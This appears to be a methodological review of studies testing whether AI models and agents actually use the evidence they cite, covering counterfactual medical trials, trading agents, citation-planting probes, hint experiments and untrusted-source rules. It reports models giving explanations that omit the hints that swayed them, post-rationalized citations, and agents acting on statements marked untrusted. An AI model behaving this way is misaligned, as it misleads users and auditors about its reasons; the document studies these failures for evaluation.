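Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models would follow evidence that no doctor should accept. They started with 203 questions about whether a treatment raised or lowered a medical outcome, each with reports of randomized trials. They built the MedCounterFact dataset by replacing the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The trial results stayed the same, so a model might read that heroin or a toaster had improved patients' health.

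The nine models usually gave the same answers after the treatments were altered. Without the trial reports, they chose the "uncertain" option more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they answered much the same for heroin as for an invented word. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's use of "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points on average.

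Some of the written reasoning identified the problem. One response said that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. More often, the reasoning continued as if nothing were wrong. For a trial about starting HIV treatment, one response included a plan to compare the "ladder" group's results with the standard group's. Another suggested that "SIM card" might refer to some kind of flat, absorbable material.

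The experiment shows that the answers depended mainly on the reported results and little on the name of the treatment. Whether this was a mistake depends on the task. The questions asked what could be concluded "given these studies", so a model that reported the studies' findings was following instructions. The failure to warn the reader is harder to defend. Mo and colleagues do not say exactly when a model should stop trusting the documents it receives, and they regard the boundary as unclear.

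The agents in Zhang and Li's study made the opposite error, keeping a familiar answer when the data pointed to another one. The two sets of models and tasks differ too much to compare directly, but one plausible reason for the opposite errors is that the trial reports stated their results in words, while the agents had to analyze the biological data, which conflicted with answers they already knew. This could also explain why the cancer-trial models followed edited abstracts almost every time.

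A tester should choose plausible edits. If an altered audit report stated that a factory had 3,000 serious defects, a purchasing agent might treat the figure as a typing error and set the report aside, even if it had relied on the original. The tester should also record whether the agent questions the report or asks for confirmation, because either is a response to the content, even if the agent's decision stays the same.

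## When agents cite market data and news, do they act on what the data say?

Trading agents are convenient to test because they make hundreds of similar decisions, often with a written reason for each. But the reasons are hard to interpret because bad news about a company and a fall in its share price tend to come together. An agent that reads about both can cite the news as its reason for selling even if it would have sold on the price alone.

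### Counting the reasons that agents give

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran trading agents based on 21 language models for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. The agents divided one portfolio among 15 US stocks and cash, and another among contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as a US recession. Each agent read prices, news summaries and a list of its holdings, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing its allocations. Another language model recorded whether each day's reasoning mentioned the news, past prices or the holdings.

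Agents in both markets mentioned news most often, followed by past prices. Yu and colleagues concluded that the Polymarket agents "rely more heavily on news signals" and that the stock agents put more emphasis on price trends. But these counts only measure what the agents wrote. The researchers never changed the news, and an agent that chose its portfolio from prices and then mentioned a suitable headline would have raised the news count as much as one that used the news to decide.

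In late August, for example, the agents cut their average cash holdings from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. GPT-4.1 cited "strong earnings momentum and positive analyst sentiment", but technology shares were rising, and the prices could have prompted the same purchases. On October 13, after two news reports that seemed hopeful, most agents switched from betting against a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire in 2025 to betting on one, although the market price hardly moved. The news is a more likely cause in this case, but a single episode with no comparison run is weak evidence.

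### Trading with no headlines or with another company's

Wang's trading benchmark includes comparison runs. It replays three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Every fifth trading day, an agent sees price figures for 56 stocks, up to three recent headlines about each, and a news score that a program calculates from the headlines. The agent must give a short reason for every order. In the normal runs, agents gave news as the reason for 29% of decisions, and Wang takes this as proof that they used the news.

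GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded each period three times with no news and three times with the news shuffled among the companies. Pairing each of these runs with a matching normal run gave 18 pairs for each change. All runs hid company names and dates to make the models less likely to recognize a period and remember what happened next.

The table shows the average change from the normal runs in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The second column is the return of each traded stock over the next five days, relative to an S&P 500 index fund.

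| Change to the news | Total return | Five-day return per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

All four intervals include zero, so the experiment found no sign that the headlines helped. But it could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 18 pairs, the results are consistent with the real headlines adding as much as 5.3 points to an agent's return over roughly a year. Returns from two normal runs of the same model differed by 5.2 points on average when only the random seed changed.

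### An input can affect decisions without improving them

The returns in the table measure whether the headlines improved a result the user cares about, such as profit. The returns cannot show that the agents ignored the headlines, because an input can change decisions without improving them.

Suppose an agent always buys the ten stocks, out of 56, with the most favourable headlines, and that favourable headlines do not predict returns. Shuffling the headlines among the stocks would replace about eight of its ten purchases but would not change its expected profit.

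A clear difference in returns would still have been evidence that the agent's decisions depended on its inputs. Prices in a replayed market are fixed, so an agent's returns can change only if its trades change.

Wang's records of individual purchases are more informative. Five of the six models in the full benchmark traded regularly, and all five were more likely to buy stocks with higher news scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score raised the probability of a purchase by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether it saw the companies' names. The average probability was 3.0%, so the largest increase more than doubled it. Yet the score's rank correlation with the next five days' returns was 0.004, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The agents seem to have followed information that had almost no value for their trades.

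These estimates come from past decisions, so they are open to confounding. Wang adjusted for the other figures in the prompt, including recent returns and trading volume, but a simple adjustment can miss part of their influence. The shuffled runs could provide a better test because they assigned headlines to stocks at random. If agents in those runs bought the stocks given favourable headlines, the headlines must have caused it. Wang compared the shuffled and normal runs on returns, decision quality and risk, but not on whether agents bought the stocks with favourable headlines.

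*TRADERBENCH* also draws conclusions about behaviour from results. It tests 12 models on cryptocurrency trading while manipulating the market data in four ways. Seven models scored about 33 and varied by less than one point, which the study attributes to "fixed non-adaptive strategies". The scores don't establish this, because different trades can earn the same score, but it is plausible that the seven models share a simple habit such as rarely trading.

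Yu and colleagues recalculated each agent's returns as if it had held its portfolio from up to 16 days earlier. They reasoned that a delay should not matter if the agents were guessing at random. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about 2%, while a two-day delay in the stock market raised them by 0.03%. The Polymarket result suggests that the agents' choices reflected current information. It cannot show whether that information came from news or prices, because a delay makes both out of date.

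### Selling after bad news

Wang's agents sold stocks with recent bad news more often than their other stocks, even when they could not see the headlines. A stock counts as having bad news if a headline reported a new, unfavourable fact about the company in the previous 72 hours. The table gives the full comparison.

| Stocks the agent held | Sold, with headlines | Sold, without headlines | Difference |
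|---|---|---|---|
| With recent bad news | 31.4% | 31.2% | +0.2 points |
| Without recent bad news | 20.3% | 23.7% | −3.4 points |
| Gap between the two | 11.1 points | 7.5 points | +3.6 points |

Prices probably explain most of the gap. Across the full benchmark, agents tended to sell the stocks that had fallen furthest from their highest price of the past year, and stocks of companies with bad news are often among them.

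Wang compared the paired runs one by one and estimated that headlines raised the rate of selling after bad news by 1.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +4.5. A large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Headlines may still have affected which stocks the agents kept. The gap was 3.6 points wider with headlines, almost entirely because the agents sold fewer of their other stocks. Some of those stocks presumably had good news, which could have led the agents to hold them. The effect of headlines is uncertain because Wang gives no interval for the change in the gap, and agents in paired runs owned different stocks once their trades diverged.

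### Opposite effects on two models

Removing the headlines raised the average share of the portfolio that agents held in stocks by 3.8 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +9.6. That average combines an increase of 13.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna with a decrease of 6.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If these changes are real, the share each model held in stocks depended on whether it had headlines, but each model's figure comes from only nine pairs.

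A smaller experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine stocks and index funds, gave the opposite result. Removing the headlines lowered the model's share in stocks by 4.3 points (interval 1.6 to 6.9). The prompt still included news scores and warnings about events such as fraud investigations, so the agent could still learn whether the news was good or bad. The two experiments therefore removed different information, even though both had a "no headlines" condition.

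The agents' worst five-day loss, one measure of risk, was 0.8 points larger without headlines than in the normal runs (interval 0.2 to 1.5) and 0.6 points larger with another company's headlines (−0.4 to 1.4). Wang concludes that the content of the headlines did not matter, because the second interval includes zero. But the two estimates are close, and taken at face value they imply that three-quarters of the reduction in losses came from the content of the real headlines and one-quarter from the presence of any headlines. The experiment is too small to tell whether that division is right, so it does not support Wang's conclusion.

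### Falls in price with and without bad news

The companion study *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) examines more closely what agents do after a stock falls by at least 3% in a day. It covers 409 falls that came with bad news and 600 falls on days without a headline reporting a clearly good or bad new fact. The second group works like a placebo group because the stocks also fell, but there was no clearly bad news to react to.

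When GPT-5.6 Luna did not know the companies' names, it bought the stock after 26% of the falls without news and 11% of those with bad news. When it knew the names, it bought after 30% and 21%. The agent appears to have been more cautious after bad news. Without the names, the difference was 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 20 points if we treat the falls as independent. This seems to contradict Wang's statement that the agent did not treat the two kinds of fall very differently.

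The two groups of falls may also differ in size or in the trend before them, and either could explain some of the difference. A tester could control for this by adding another company's bad headline to a random sample of the falls without news and checking whether the agent bought those stocks less often.

Before deciding whether to buy, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a detailed analysis in three steps. It described the news, judged whether the company's long-term earnings would change, and estimated how large a fall in the share price the news justified. When it knew the companies' names, it judged 368 of 385 falls to be larger than the news justified, and it bought after 96% of all the falls. It bought so often that the content of the news can have had little influence on the decision.

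The same model behaved very differently when it made the decision in a single step, selling the stock short (a bet on a further fall) in 42% of cases. The questions it had to answer before deciding seem to have affected its decisions more than differences between news stories did.

### Predictions that survive altered data

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured predictions instead of profits. They tested five GPT-4o-based trading agents on ten large US stocks, at 30 moments each between January 2022 and June 2023. They changed or removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and altered technical and financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, depending on the agent. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly reciting patterns remembered from training.

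Comparing predictions tests dependence more directly, but the agreement rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose altering the data made an agent's predictions unrelated to its original ones, but it predicted a rise 80% of the time in both conditions. Its predictions would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agreement rate of 69% could therefore come from an agent that responded strongly to the data.

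The 18% to 31% of predictions that changed could also overstate how much the agents depend on the data. The researchers did not report how often predictions changed when they reran an agent on the original data, so some of the changes may be random variation. They also combined several kinds of change and did not check whether predictions moved in the direction the new data supported.

Memory is still a credible explanation. The test period ended before GPT-4o's training data did, and in a separate quiz GPT-4o and two other models scored 85% to 93% on questions about past prices and market events. But a model may not use its memory of a period when it trades. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, but adding company names to the market data it was given did not improve its forecasts.

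### Forecasts from invented market data

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether professional-looking data make agents willing to answer questions that nobody can answer reliably. Each question asked whether an asset such as Bitcoin would be worth more at a later date. The agent could give a probability, search the web (which could not reveal the future), or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment and regards declining as the right choice.

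The experiment used 12 models and 24 asset-date pairs. Each question came with a panel of market data in one of four versions.

| Panel | Figures | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Real prices and recent change, one momentum indicator and trading volume | 24.5% |
| Full | The short panel's data plus real moving averages, more indicators and a label for the market trend | 37.6% |
| Full, with indicators replaced | Real prices and trend label, but six indicators from an earlier date | 38.3% |
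| Full, wholly invented | Prices, trend label and indicators all from another date | 36.8% |

The "invented" figures were real values for the same asset at another time, so they were false for the date in question. Aggarwal made them consistent with one another so that a model could not detect the substitution by checking the arithmetic.

The wholly invented panel produced almost the same commitment rate as the real one, with a difference of −0.8 points (90% confidence interval −4.5 to +2.7). Aggarwal calls the two panels equivalent because this interval lies within a margin of ±5 points. In the main text, Aggarwal describes that margin as set in advance, but in an appendix acknowledges choosing it after seeing the estimate for the panel with replaced indicators. The margin is also wide, given that the full panel raised commitment by only 13 points over the short one.

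That 13-point increase is the effect of adding more indicators to a panel the agent already had. Aggarwal's text and charts sometimes call the shorter panel "no panel", but it contained prices and two indicators.

Another experiment did include a question with no data. Across 40 cases, the models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two prices and 54.0% when given a full panel. In a third experiment, with seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. Both results suggest the presence of data had a larger effect than the 13 points, although the real panels also added information.

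### Three models account for most of the effect

The averages hide large differences between models. The three Claude models account for most of the effect, and the table shows their commitment rates.

| Model | Short panel | Full real panel | Full panel with indicators replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

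Four other models never committed, but one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable answers in 75% of cases, and Aggarwal counted these as not committing. Two OpenAI models and Gemma committed 88% to 100% of the time with every panel. The commitment rates of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0% to between 4% and 17%.

Models that always make the same choice pull the average difference towards zero. Five of the 12 models always made the same choice about committing, whether the panel was real or had its indicators replaced, so a 5-point difference across all 12 would mean a difference of nearly 9 points among the seven that varied. When Aggarwal analysed only those seven, replacing the indicators changed commitment by 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to +5.4, which no longer fits within the margin.

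Among the three Claude models, replacing the indicators increased commitment by 11.1 points, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 18.1. Aggarwal describes the false panel as more persuasive than the real one. Both panels had the same format, so the format cannot explain the difference. If the difference is real, these models were responding to the panel's content, perhaps because the older figures showed a clearer trend.

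The evidence is mixed on whether agents act on the market data and news they cite. The same models committed 40.3% of the time whether the panels were real or wholly invented, though the interval for that comparison extends 11 points either way. In a new set of 48 cases, replacing the indicators raised commitment among the seven responsive models by 2.6 points, which could be chance.

The differences between models also depend on the questions. On another set, about cryptocurrencies, sports and the weather, Claude Opus 4.8 committed 86.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Neither model has a fixed level of susceptibility across tasks.

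### Could the models read the panels?

In the experiment with 40 cases, Aggarwal also gave the models a full panel of figures that visibly belonged to another asset. Commitment fell from 54.0% to 3.5%, below the rate with no data, so the models must have processed enough of the panel to detect the wrong asset. A tester who used only this easily detected placebo might have concluded that the models depended heavily on the figures, when they may have been rejecting data about something else.

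As a positive control, the models answered questions that the data could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. They made one mistake in 859 answers, so failure to read the figures is unlikely to explain why they behaved similarly with real and invented data. However, this control came from the experiment on cryptocurrencies, sports and the weather, which used the short market panels. Reading a number correctly also does not show that a model would use it in a forecast.

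Aggarwal also tested an instruction against a placebo. Telling the models to judge whether a question was answerable before acting lowered commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to "be thorough and diligent" lowered it only to 47.6%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the first instruction's content, so the models' willingness to commit could respond strongly to what they were told.

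### Did the forecasts follow the figures?

An agent given a market panel chooses whether to forecast and in which direction. The study's main comparison covers only the first choice. Two agents could each make a forecast on 40% of the questions, whether the panel is real or invented. If one predicts a rise whenever the panel shows rising prices and the other always predicts a rise, their commitment rates are the same, but only the first agent uses the figures to choose its forecast.

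Most of the commitments were also cautious. With the full panel in the 40-case experiment, models gave a probability 54.0% of the time, but it was at least 15 points away from 50% in only 7.5% of decisions. Answering an unpredictable question with "52%" expresses nearly as much uncertainty as declining to answer. The study therefore shows that data made models more willing to give a number, but not that it made them confident about the future.

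Aggarwal did not directly test whether the direction of a forecast followed the panel, but some of the results suggest that it did. In the 40-case experiment, models that answered the same question agreed 90% of the time, mostly forecasting that the recent trend would continue. Given one asset that rose and one that fell, the models had assigned the higher probability of rising to the one that fell 65% of the time. Forecasts unrelated to the data would have made this mistake about 50% of the time, so the models were probably following price trends that then reversed.

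This evidence is indirect. Because the models agreed with one another, their 257 forecasts contain much less information than 257 independent forecasts would. The corresponding figure was already 58% without any panel, so part of the pattern may come from what the models believed about an asset based on its name.

A direct test would give the same question two invented panels, one with rising prices and one with falling prices, and require a probability every time:

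direction effect = average probability of a rise with the rising panel − average probability of a rise with the falling panel

Requiring an answer in every case matters because the cases in which a model chooses to commit may differ between the two panels. A result near zero, if measured precisely enough, would mean that the models were not using the figures to choose a direction. A clearly positive result would mean that they were, even if they committed equally often on both panels.

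Aggarwal's panels with replaced indicators cannot provide this test. The replacements came from dates when the price was moving in the same direction as the real price, so an agent that followed the false indicators would usually make the same forecast as one that followed the true price. In one response to a panel with false figures, a model wrote that "Bitcoin is in a confirmed downtrend" and cited its moving averages. This response would qualify as a decision based on market data in a count like the one in Yu and colleagues' study. The model may have relied on the false averages, or it may have chosen its forecast for another reason and cited them afterwards.

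## Does an agent cite the wrong input, or leave out one that mattered?

An agent explaining a decision can cite an input that made no difference to it, or leave out one that did. Testers check for wrong citations by giving the agent something irrelevant to cite, and for omissions by changing an input that the agent did not mention.

### Planting a few words in an uncited passage

Post-rationalization means reaching an answer first and attaching a plausible citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation records where an answer came from, adding irrelevant text to other documents should not move it, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this with a method now known as the planting probe:

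1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from the answer and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the statement.

They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The planted text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

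These are raw rates. To know how many citations the planted words caused, a tester also needs to measure how often the model cites the same passages without those words.

### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan added this control when they repeated the probe in September 2026. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters.

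In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

They calculated the effect of planting as a difference:

effect of planting = P(cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(cites the same passage | no words planted)

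In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. This makes the second probability zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and because the model always picked the most probable next token, it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% interval |
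|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and its answers are longer, and either difference could explain its lower rate. A single rate therefore cannot describe how a model cites in general.

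In another version, Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words. Here they had to measure the control, because a model might cite the out-of-place passage even without the planted words. Across all the models they tested, this happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

These rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from how the two teams counted, because Wallat's team kept only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the original statement. But even if the model never cited the altered passage in the excluded cases, the rate across all cases would be at least 36%. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, such as the model or the prompt.

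### A misleading rate of 79% to 90%

Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases. A researcher who reported only this figure could have concluded that nearly all citations were unfaithful.

The high rate came from how the passages were selected. Every passage in this group already had a citation in the original answer, so the control rate was 100%. Planting appeared to reduce citations by 10 to 21 percentage points from that rate, but the comparison could not have shown an increase.

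When they instead counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, the control fell to almost zero and the effect of planting was 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the specific statement, so their 55% figure for this kind of passage does not have the same fault.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model. All three had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. If this training also taught a model to cite the passages it used, fewer of these agents' citations should have moved.

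None of the agents improved detectably on any of the four datasets. The only significant change was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original model, moving 5.9% of its citations compared with 2.9%. The study could usually have detected a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement is possible.

The result is unsurprising, because the training did not reward any aspect of citation. But it comes from a setup unfamiliar to the agents, since Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages and they normally run their own searches. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the probe did not test the two models on the same questions.

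### Does a moved citation show that the original was unfaithful?

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for the moved citations, which is that the model may have been following instructions. The prompt told it to use only the passages and to give one citation per sentence, and after the planting, the altered passage contained some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

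A more basic problem is that the moved citation appears only in the second of the probe's two runs. In the first run, the model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the passage about him and cited that passage correctly. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text does not change where the model gets its answer, but they did not test that assumption.

A citation that doesn't change is equally hard to interpret. A model that learned the answer in training could still cite the passage that states it most fully, and planting a few words elsewhere might not change which passage it cites.

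The probe shows that matching words can be enough to make the model cite an input. The model's citations are therefore less reliable as evidence of where its answers came from, but the probe doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar pattern inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it the same question with a document that contained the answer and with an irrelevant one of the same form, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the important part was the state at the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying it could restore or suppress the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

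They conclude that whether the model cites a document depends partly on matching names in the question and the document, and that this matching runs alongside the process of answering. If larger models work the same way, a citation could change while the source of the answer stayed the same. However, they studied single-sentence documents, and mainly tested whether the model cites rather than which of several passages it cites.

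### Changing the fact instead of moving the words

A tester has to change the fact in the passages to find out whether the answer depended on them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that then gives the false value has used the passages, while one that gives the original value has answered from memory.

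Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Khan and Bhuyan started from, the figure was 35 of 426 (8.2%). The other 92% followed the false date, so they depended on the passages. This is a reason not to assume that an answer came from memory whenever a few planted words could move its citation.

The models usually cited a passage even when they answered from memory. The four models with at least three billion parameters did so for 89% to 100% of these answers, about the same proportion as for answers taken from the passages. All the citations for answers from memory were wrong, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage.

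Developers often check citations automatically by asking another model whether the cited passage supports the claim. When Abbas and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the checker did no better than chance at picking out the 35 that came from memory, even though the cited passages contradicted all 35.

The rates also depend on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the new date was two to five years from the original, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In about a quarter of cases, the larger 14-billion-parameter version's answer included both dates and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as following the passages because the false date was still in them.

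### Sources that an agent used but did not cite

Agents that write research reports can lose a source at many points, because information passes through several agents before it reaches the final text. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared sentences written by each agent with the material it had received. They looked for text that supported the sentence, then checked whether that text had a source and whether the agent had passed on all the citations.

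In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agents that write research notes made a mistake in 70.8% of the sampled sentences that needed a citation. The main agent, which assembles the report, did so in 30.9%. The mistakes included relying on uncited material and naming only some of the sources.

These checks can find a supporting passage that the agent failed to cite, but they cannot show that the passage affected what the agent wrote. They also miss any input that influenced the decision but not the wording of the explanation. For example, a sales brochure might make a purchasing agent more favourable to a supplier, while the agent's written reasons mention only price and delivery.

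### Treating ignored inputs as negative controls

Suppose the purchasing agent says it ignored the brochure. If that is true, replacing the brochure with another supplier's should not change the agent's decision. The brochure then serves as a negative control exposure.

In a study of patients, an effect usually points to a fault in the analysis, but here a tester who finds one can conclude that the agent's statement was wrong, provided they kept the rest of the file fixed and allowed for the effect of rewording.

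An agent that says it ignored the brochure makes a stronger claim than one that doesn't mention it. People often give only their main reasons, and an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the reasons it gives. Most experiments on omitted inputs test whether agents fail to mention an input, rather than whether they deny using it.

### Hints that change an answer

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* describes the best-known version, which Anthropic published in 2025 and which used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer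 than those that mentioned it.

*Lie to Me* extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints pointed to a wrong answer and were often blunter than Anthropic's. One was the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another was a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study, which shows how much the result depends on the method.

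The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. The table compares two ways of judging the same responses. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program counted any response that contained certain phrases as an acknowledgement, and three other models judged the rest.

| Hint | Responses that followed it | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the other method |
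|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the grading program | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models almost always acknowledge following a professor when measured by one method, but only about half the time when measured by the other. Both results can be right, since a model may mention the professor and then present its choice as the result of its own reasoning.

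Some of the apparent omissions may also be due to chance. *Lie to Me* counted a response as influenced if the answer changed to the hinted option, but it ran each question only once without a hint. Suppose rerunning the models would have produced the hinted answer anyway in 3% of the 5,976 runs for each kind of hint, or about 180 times. In those runs, the models would have had no influence to acknowledge. They would make up 28% of the responses attributed to the supposed earlier answer, but only 6% of those attributed to unauthorized information. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

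Users who see only the final answer will learn less about the hints than those who can read the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and final answers in the same set of responses for words related to the hint. Among responses influenced by the hint, 55.4% had these words only in the reasoning, 32.4% had them in both places, and 11.8% had them in neither. The words were thus missing from the final answer about two-thirds of the time.

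This does not mean the models were hiding it. The prompt asked them to select an option, so a short answer may have given no reasons. The search was also crude, since words such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the scoring itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look more closely at one option and find a real argument for it. That argument would then be part of the reason for the answer, though the explanation would still leave out what prompted it. The omission matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the hint had an effect, even if everything the model wrote is accurate.

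### Placebo labels for automated judges

A language model that judges the quality of other models' writing usually explains its choice in terms of accuracy, completeness or style. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels that give no information about quality also affect the choice.

Five small models judged pairs of summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little difference to judge. The summaries appeared without labels, with labels saying whether a language model or an older program had written them, with those labels swapped, or with a placebo badge that looked credible but carried no information.

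The placebo badge affected several of the five judges. Three scored 1.00, meaning that all of the measured change in their choices was towards the summary the badge favoured. This score measures only the direction of the change, so a judge that went from choosing a summary 50% of the time to 51% would score the same as one that went from 50% to 90%. The effects may have been small. In a related test, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the judges' choices moved towards it by only 4 to 11 percentage points.

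With the original labels, all of the change was towards the summary that the labels favoured. When the labels were swapped, the judges barely moved towards the newly favoured summary, although a judge that followed the labels should have switched. The judges may have been responding more to the presence of labels than to their content.

Tapwal and colleagues also found that some explanations sounded as if they agreed with the label even when the choice had not changed. This happened in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B. They do not give the rate for explanations written without a label, so it is unclear how much of this apparent agreement the labels caused.

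Requiring the judge to quote evidence before scoring generally reduced the effect of the labels. It also made the judge declare a tie in 82% to 94% of unlabelled comparisons, up from almost none. A tie is a sensible verdict on two paraphrases, but a judge that called every comparison a tie would seem just as resistant to labels. Pairs in which one summary is clearly better would serve as a positive control.

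### Changing only the source of a statement

Instructions often tell an agent which sources it may rely on. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents follow such rules. In each of 450 tasks, an agent had to choose its next action, such as exchanging an item for a customer. The instructions allowed current user requests and trusted records to determine the action, but not external notes or old records.

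The researchers then added one statement that either supported the correct action or proposed another one. They ran the task twice with the same statement in the same position, and changed only a marker that described its source as trusted or untrusted. Across five models, switching the marker changed 5.4% of choices when the statement proposed another action (0.8% to 15.0% in individual models) and 1.7% when it supported the correct one. Each choice was either which tool to use or a detail such as the recipient of an email.

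An agent that obeys the rule should respond to the marker, so a change in its action is not necessarily a fault. Relabelling a competing statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of the choices and made 1.2% wrong. The error rates are a more direct test of whether the agents ignored what they were told to ignore.

| Statement added to the task | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Supports the correct action, trusted | 5.7% |
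| Supports the correct action, untrusted | 6.0% |
| Proposes another action, trusted | 12.2% |
| Proposes another action, untrusted | 9.5% |

The agents did not completely ignore untrusted statements. An untrusted statement that proposed another action raised the error rate by 2.8 percentage points (last row compared with the first), about half as much as a trusted one. The longer prompt probably does not explain the increase, because untrusted statements that supported the correct action did not increase errors.

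An input can also seem irrelevant until another one is removed. In one task, a traveller authorized two checked bags, while an old preference in the file was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers deleted the authorization, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it chose two again. A tester who altered the preference only while the authorization was present might have concluded that the model ignored the preference.

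Liao and colleagues told the agents which inputs to ignore but did not ask them what they had relied on. Their results show that agents can use inputs despite such instructions, but not whether the agents would report doing so. To test that, a researcher could ask for an explanation after each decision and select the cases where the agent says it ignored the untrusted statement.

### Does a stated probability contain everything behind the decision?

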